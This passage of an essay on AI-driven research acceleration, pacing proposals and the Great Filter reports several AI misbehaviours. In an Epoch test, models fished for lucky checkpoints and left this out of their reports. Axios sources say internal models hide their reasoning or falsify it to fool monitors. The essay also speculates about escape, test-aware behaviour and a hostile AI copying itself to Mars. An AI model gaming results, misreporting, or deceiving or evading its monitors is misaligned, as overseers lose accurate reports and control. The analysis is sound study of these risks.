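1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

Suppose AI works ten times as fast as people and can do 90 per cent of capability research but only 60 per cent of safety research. Capability research then speeds up by a factor of 5.3 and safety research by a factor of 2.2. Even an infinitely fast AI couldn't speed up safety research by more than a factor of 2.5, because people would still have to do the other 40 per cent.

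These shares are invented, but there is a reason to expect a difference in that direction. Capability researchers can usually measure whether a model has improved, while safety researchers who want to know whether it has hidden goals often have no known answer to check against. Some safety work, such as finding software flaws or attacks that get past a model's restrictions, is easier to check, and AI may help with it as much as with capability research. Developers can also narrow the difference by giving safety projects a larger share of their computing power.

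MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the total research effort of AI systems could grow 25-fold or more each year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent. They think this would probably compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. Mathematics and computer science would speed up most, because researchers there can work by reasoning and simulation. Drug development would speed up less, and elections, court cases and treaty negotiations perhaps hardly at all.

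To show what this might feel like, they imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert wrote that if the White House had been forced to decide within a day, its course "would have been quite different and filled with far more risks".

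A natural reply is that people should concentrate on aligning superintelligence and then ask it to deal with everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. There is little point, for example, in screening drug candidates by hand if an AI will soon do it far better. But they give several reasons why other problems can't wait:

- **The danger comes first.** Somebody could use a moderately capable AI to seize a country before there is a superintelligence to stop them, and would then control the superintelligence too.
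- **Preparation takes years.** Governments need time to negotiate treaties and build institutions, and elected leaders usually stay in office for years.
- **Early rules last.** The last major international agreement on outer space stayed practically unchanged for nearly 60 years.
- **Agreement gets harder.** Almost everyone will support limits on power until they know who stands to gain from removing them.

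The argument is strongest for institutions, because faster thinking doesn't help much with work that takes several elections. It is weaker for technical safety problems, where an AI might do a year's work in a week, but that help still has to come before the danger. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to start collecting data and writing well-defined questions now, so that AI can be useful a few months sooner.

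How much research AI can do without people is an open question. Epoch AI tested part of it in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). It gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a way of improving another model in the later stages of its training that would beat a strong existing method. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

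Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it also slowed training, and part of the improvement came from repeating runs until one did well by luck. Adjusting for both lowers the figure to 15 per cent, and most of that seems to have come from methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The models' reports were also misleading. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5's working notes described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Newer models, which had probably seen the human method in training, scored higher but still didn't match it.

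These results are compatible with METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled in speed, largely because of AI. An assistant can make researchers much faster without being able to replace them, and the Epoch test examined only whether AI could replace them. The test covers one research problem, and Owen and Bye expect later models to do better, since recent ones already score far higher than models of a year earlier would have.

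The test also covered capability research, not safety research. The lucky runs were fairly easy to catch because Epoch had a score, a baseline and a known human result to compare with. If an AI instead reported that a new training method removes deceptive tendencies, but had picked out the most flattering results, people might find out only after they had relied on them. So for the safety research that is hardest to check, people's time for checking will probably limit progress long before the number of AI researchers does.

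### When going faster is safer

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slowing capability growth to let safety work catch up can backfire. In their model, the risk in a given year depends on the level of technology, rising at first and later falling as people grow richer and spend more on safety. A society that develops faster spends fewer years at each dangerous level. If it passes through every level twice as fast, and the yearly risk at each level stays the same, the sum of the yearly risks halves.

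If a dangerous stage lasts 20 years and carries a risk of 1 per cent a year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. If people get through it in ten years at the same annual risk, the total is about 10 per cent. Stopping partway is the worst choice, because the risk continues every year and people get no closer to the end of the stage.

MacAskill and Moorhouse partly support the argument about wealth. They note that richer societies seem to invest more in safety and fight fewer wars, but add that this helps with AI only if people receive the wealth before AI becomes catastrophically dangerous.

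Slowing AI development reduces the total risk if adequate safety would arrive on the same date either way. Suppose AI becomes dangerous in two years at full speed or in eight if people slow down, and adequate safety arrives in twelve years in both cases. If each dangerous year carries a 2 per cent risk, full speed means ten dangerous years and a total risk of 18 per cent, while slowing down means four dangerous years and a total risk of 8 per cent. But if researchers need stronger models before they can learn how to make them safe, slowing capability might also delay adequate safety by six years. The dangerous period would then start later but still last ten years, so the total risk would again be 18 per cent.

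A slowdown reduces the risk of capability outrunning safety only if it delays dangerous capabilities by longer than it delays safety work. Whether it does probably depends on the kind of safety work. Passing laws, setting up inspections and improving ventilation against plagues mostly take time, but researchers studying how a very capable model deceives its testers may need the model itself, which a slowdown would delay. Some risk also comes with each new generation of AI, regardless of the time between them. If each has a 1 per cent chance of escaping control, twenty generations carry a total risk of about 18 per cent, and more if haste leads to poorer testing.

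Whether speed is useful or harmful may also depend on its timing. MacAskill and Moorhouse list three ways to slow the most chaotic period: a large lead for one group of countries, which could then be more careful; regulation, such as compulsory testing before release; and an earlier start. Starting earlier could help because if researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms now, fewer will be left for AI systems to find all at once later. But it would also use up time that safety researchers might have needed.

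Even a successful slowdown can do harm by delaying medical cures. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) recalled that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He still argued that capability had to advance more slowly so that risk prevention could keep up. In his January essay he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable, but he explained in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer.

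### Doubts inside the laboratories

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios journalist Madison Mills (2026) reported on 24 November that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

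According to the same sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it to satisfy the people and programs monitoring them. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", which would defeat many current safety methods. Several employees also fear that executives will put profit first.

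OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and had already delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. It added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

The report doesn't show what proportion of staff share these doubts, and worried employees have more reason than others to talk to a journalist. It also gives no test results that outsiders could examine. But the worried employees have seen models that outsiders haven't, and the companies didn't dispute in their replies that the problem exists.

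Anthropic's remark about internal models matters because staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. Keeping them there would protect the public from misuse by customers, but it wouldn't slow capability research. A company might put more of its strongest model's time into building the next one. Outsiders would also see less of what the model could do, so governments and rival companies would find it harder to judge how quickly the gap was changing.

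### Limits on pace

The main proposals for a speed limit on AI development had not been adopted by early December 2026. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published one on 22 November. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI主动提议给AI发展“限速”，警告2027年AI或开始自我加速* (2026), a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story, he wants companies to agree on common ceilings that no developer would exceed until researchers had reached specific milestones in understanding and monitoring AI. He warned that AI could begin to accelerate its own development as early as 2027. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. Pachocki didn't say how high the first ceiling should be or when it would take effect.

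Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that the ceilings could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, so it has the weakness Kaplan identified: it doesn't measure what a model gains in later training. Pachocki also wants to use other measures, which the ceilings would need to account for those gains.

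Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, proposes principles for legislation and describes steps that Anthropic is taking voluntarily. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists five principles:

1. Developers must assess risks.
2. They must submit to testing and audits.
3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
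4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human help.
5. Developers pace the frontier as a whole.

Only the last two limit speed directly, though the others would make a limit easier to enforce. California and New York already have safety laws for frontier models, but they mainly cover disclosing and managing risk and don't cap the rate of progress. Political support for a limit is uncertain. The Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026, and some members of Congress want a special Senate committee on AI, but President Trump has opposed broad limits.

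Even a strict American law might not give enough time to make AI safe. Eli Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, which produces scenarios about advanced AI, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States needs a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the offer is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing the American lead.

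Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Lifland replies that nobody is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the work.

The disagreement is largely about how long safety work will take. If it needs eighteen months and the United States is two years ahead, a domestic slowdown could be enough. If it needs ten years, a domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the problem was solved, and only an international agreement could provide enough time. The Epoch test modestly supports Lifland's doubts about automated safety research, but a single test of capability research can't show how many years safety work will need.

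Both companies are asking for the enforceable promise described in the racing game. It is encouraging that the heads of two leading competitors want roughly the same thing, because voluntary restraint by one alone would mainly help the other. But each also has commercial reasons to prefer rules it can already meet, so outsiders should look closely at the level of any ceiling the companies propose.

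### Whether other planets offer a refuge

Garrett proposes two remedies for a civilisation in our position, regulation and the settlement of other planets. He is pessimistic about regulation because researchers are so numerous and scattered. That is true of AI research in general, but the models that worry Axios's sources come from a few companies with enormous computing centres, which inspectors can find much more easily than individual researchers. Inspection gets harder as better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for the same capability, which is another reason to set limits early.

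Garrett argues that settling several planets would spread the risk. If AI destroyed one settlement, others might survive and learn from the failure. He also suggests using distant outposts to test advanced AI without endangering everyone.

Distance would protect a Mars settlement from some disasters better than others. An engineered virus wouldn't reach Mars unless a ship carried it, and a nuclear war on Earth might leave the settlement untouched. But a hostile AI could send a copy of itself by radio, with the signal taking about 3 to 22 minutes to arrive, and the copy could look for badly protected computers. Settlers would depend on computers for their air and water. They could refuse software from Earth, but an AI with its own rockets could follow them, since machines don't need air or food on the way.

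A test site on another planet would contain an accident that needed physical contact to do harm, but researchers would have to send results back to Earth, and the AI could use those messages to influence them. A model that behaved well on Mars because it suspected it was being tested might behave differently on Earth.

Timing is a more serious problem. A settlement protects humanity only if it can survive without supplies from Earth, and Garrett expects this to take decades or centuries. He also notes the irony that AI will probably be a key tool for building it. Suppose that the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10 per cent, that half of such catastrophes would stay on Earth, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of having an independent settlement in time. The settlement would then lower the risk of extinction by

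10% × 50% × 10% = 0.5 percentage points

That isn't negligible if the whole human future is at stake, but it would save nobody on Earth. An isolated refuge in Antarctica or under the sea might protect people from a virus almost as well and be built much sooner and more cheaply.

Expansion into space can also create dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that whoever is most willing to grab resources there could gain a permanent advantage. They suggest an international agreement not to send missions beyond the Solar System without wide approval, at least for a time. Such an agreement would become part of the Great Filter only if nobody ever lifted it, because a civilisation can wait a few centuries and still fill the Galaxy.

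### What every other civilisation would have tried

The objection to all these remedies is that if AI really has stopped nearly every civilisation, others presumably thought of regulation, safety research and settling other planets too. Shulman (2012), in *Future Filter Fatalism*, compares our position to an old story in which a man meets Death in Damascus and learns that Death is coming for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death had been due to meet him all along.

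If a late filter stops almost every civilisation, it also stops almost all of those that try to avoid it. Our adopting a strategy is therefore evidence that civilisations like ours tend to adopt it, and so that it tends to fail. Hanson had hoped that learning about a late filter would help humanity get past it. Shulman answers that many civilisations must have noticed the silence and worried about it, but still failed to get past the filter.

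The strength of this argument depends on how many civilisations there were. Suppose that N of them reached our stage, that a share f tried a particular strategy, and that no more than about one went on to expand. The strategy's success rate can't then have been much above

1 / (N × f)

With a million civilisations, the limits are:

| Share that tried the strategy | Civilisations that tried it | Highest likely success rate |
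|---|---|---|
| Half | 500,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in a million | 1 | No useful limit |

Shulman allows an exception for a strategy that became possible only through a bizarre fluke. A common strategy could also improve our chances while leaving us almost certain to fail, for instance from one in a million to one in 500,000. An article on the EA Forum, a discussion site about doing good effectively, concludes that people should prioritise strategies they expect to be very uncommon. But many civilisations would reach that conclusion too. Each might choose a different unusual plan, so the silence couldn't rule out any particular one, but it would still show that looking for an unusual plan nearly always fails.

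Even on its own terms, the argument doesn't favour giving up. Doing nothing is also a strategy, and probably a common one, so the silence is equally strong evidence against it. We can infer from the silence only that other civilisations didn't expand where we could see them. If some regulated AI successfully and then stayed at home for a billion years, regulation kept them alive even though it didn't lead to expansion.

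All of this depends on the cosmic claim. If no other civilisation reached our stage, N is zero, nobody has tried these strategies before, and the formula sets no limit on how well they could work. The local claim doesn't require earlier civilisations, so someone who accepts it can judge an audit, a capability ceiling or a treaty with China by ordinary evidence about companies, governments and AI systems.

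Suppose someone is unsure, and gives a 5 per cent probability to the cosmic claim and 95 per cent to there having been no civilisations before ours. Suppose also that a treaty would do nothing in the first case and would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 to 10 per cent in the second. On average, the treaty would lower the risk by 9.5 percentage points instead of 10. Someone who accepts SIA may give a late filter a probability much higher than 5 per cent, and so expect less from the treaty, but would still have no reason to expect a better outcome without one.
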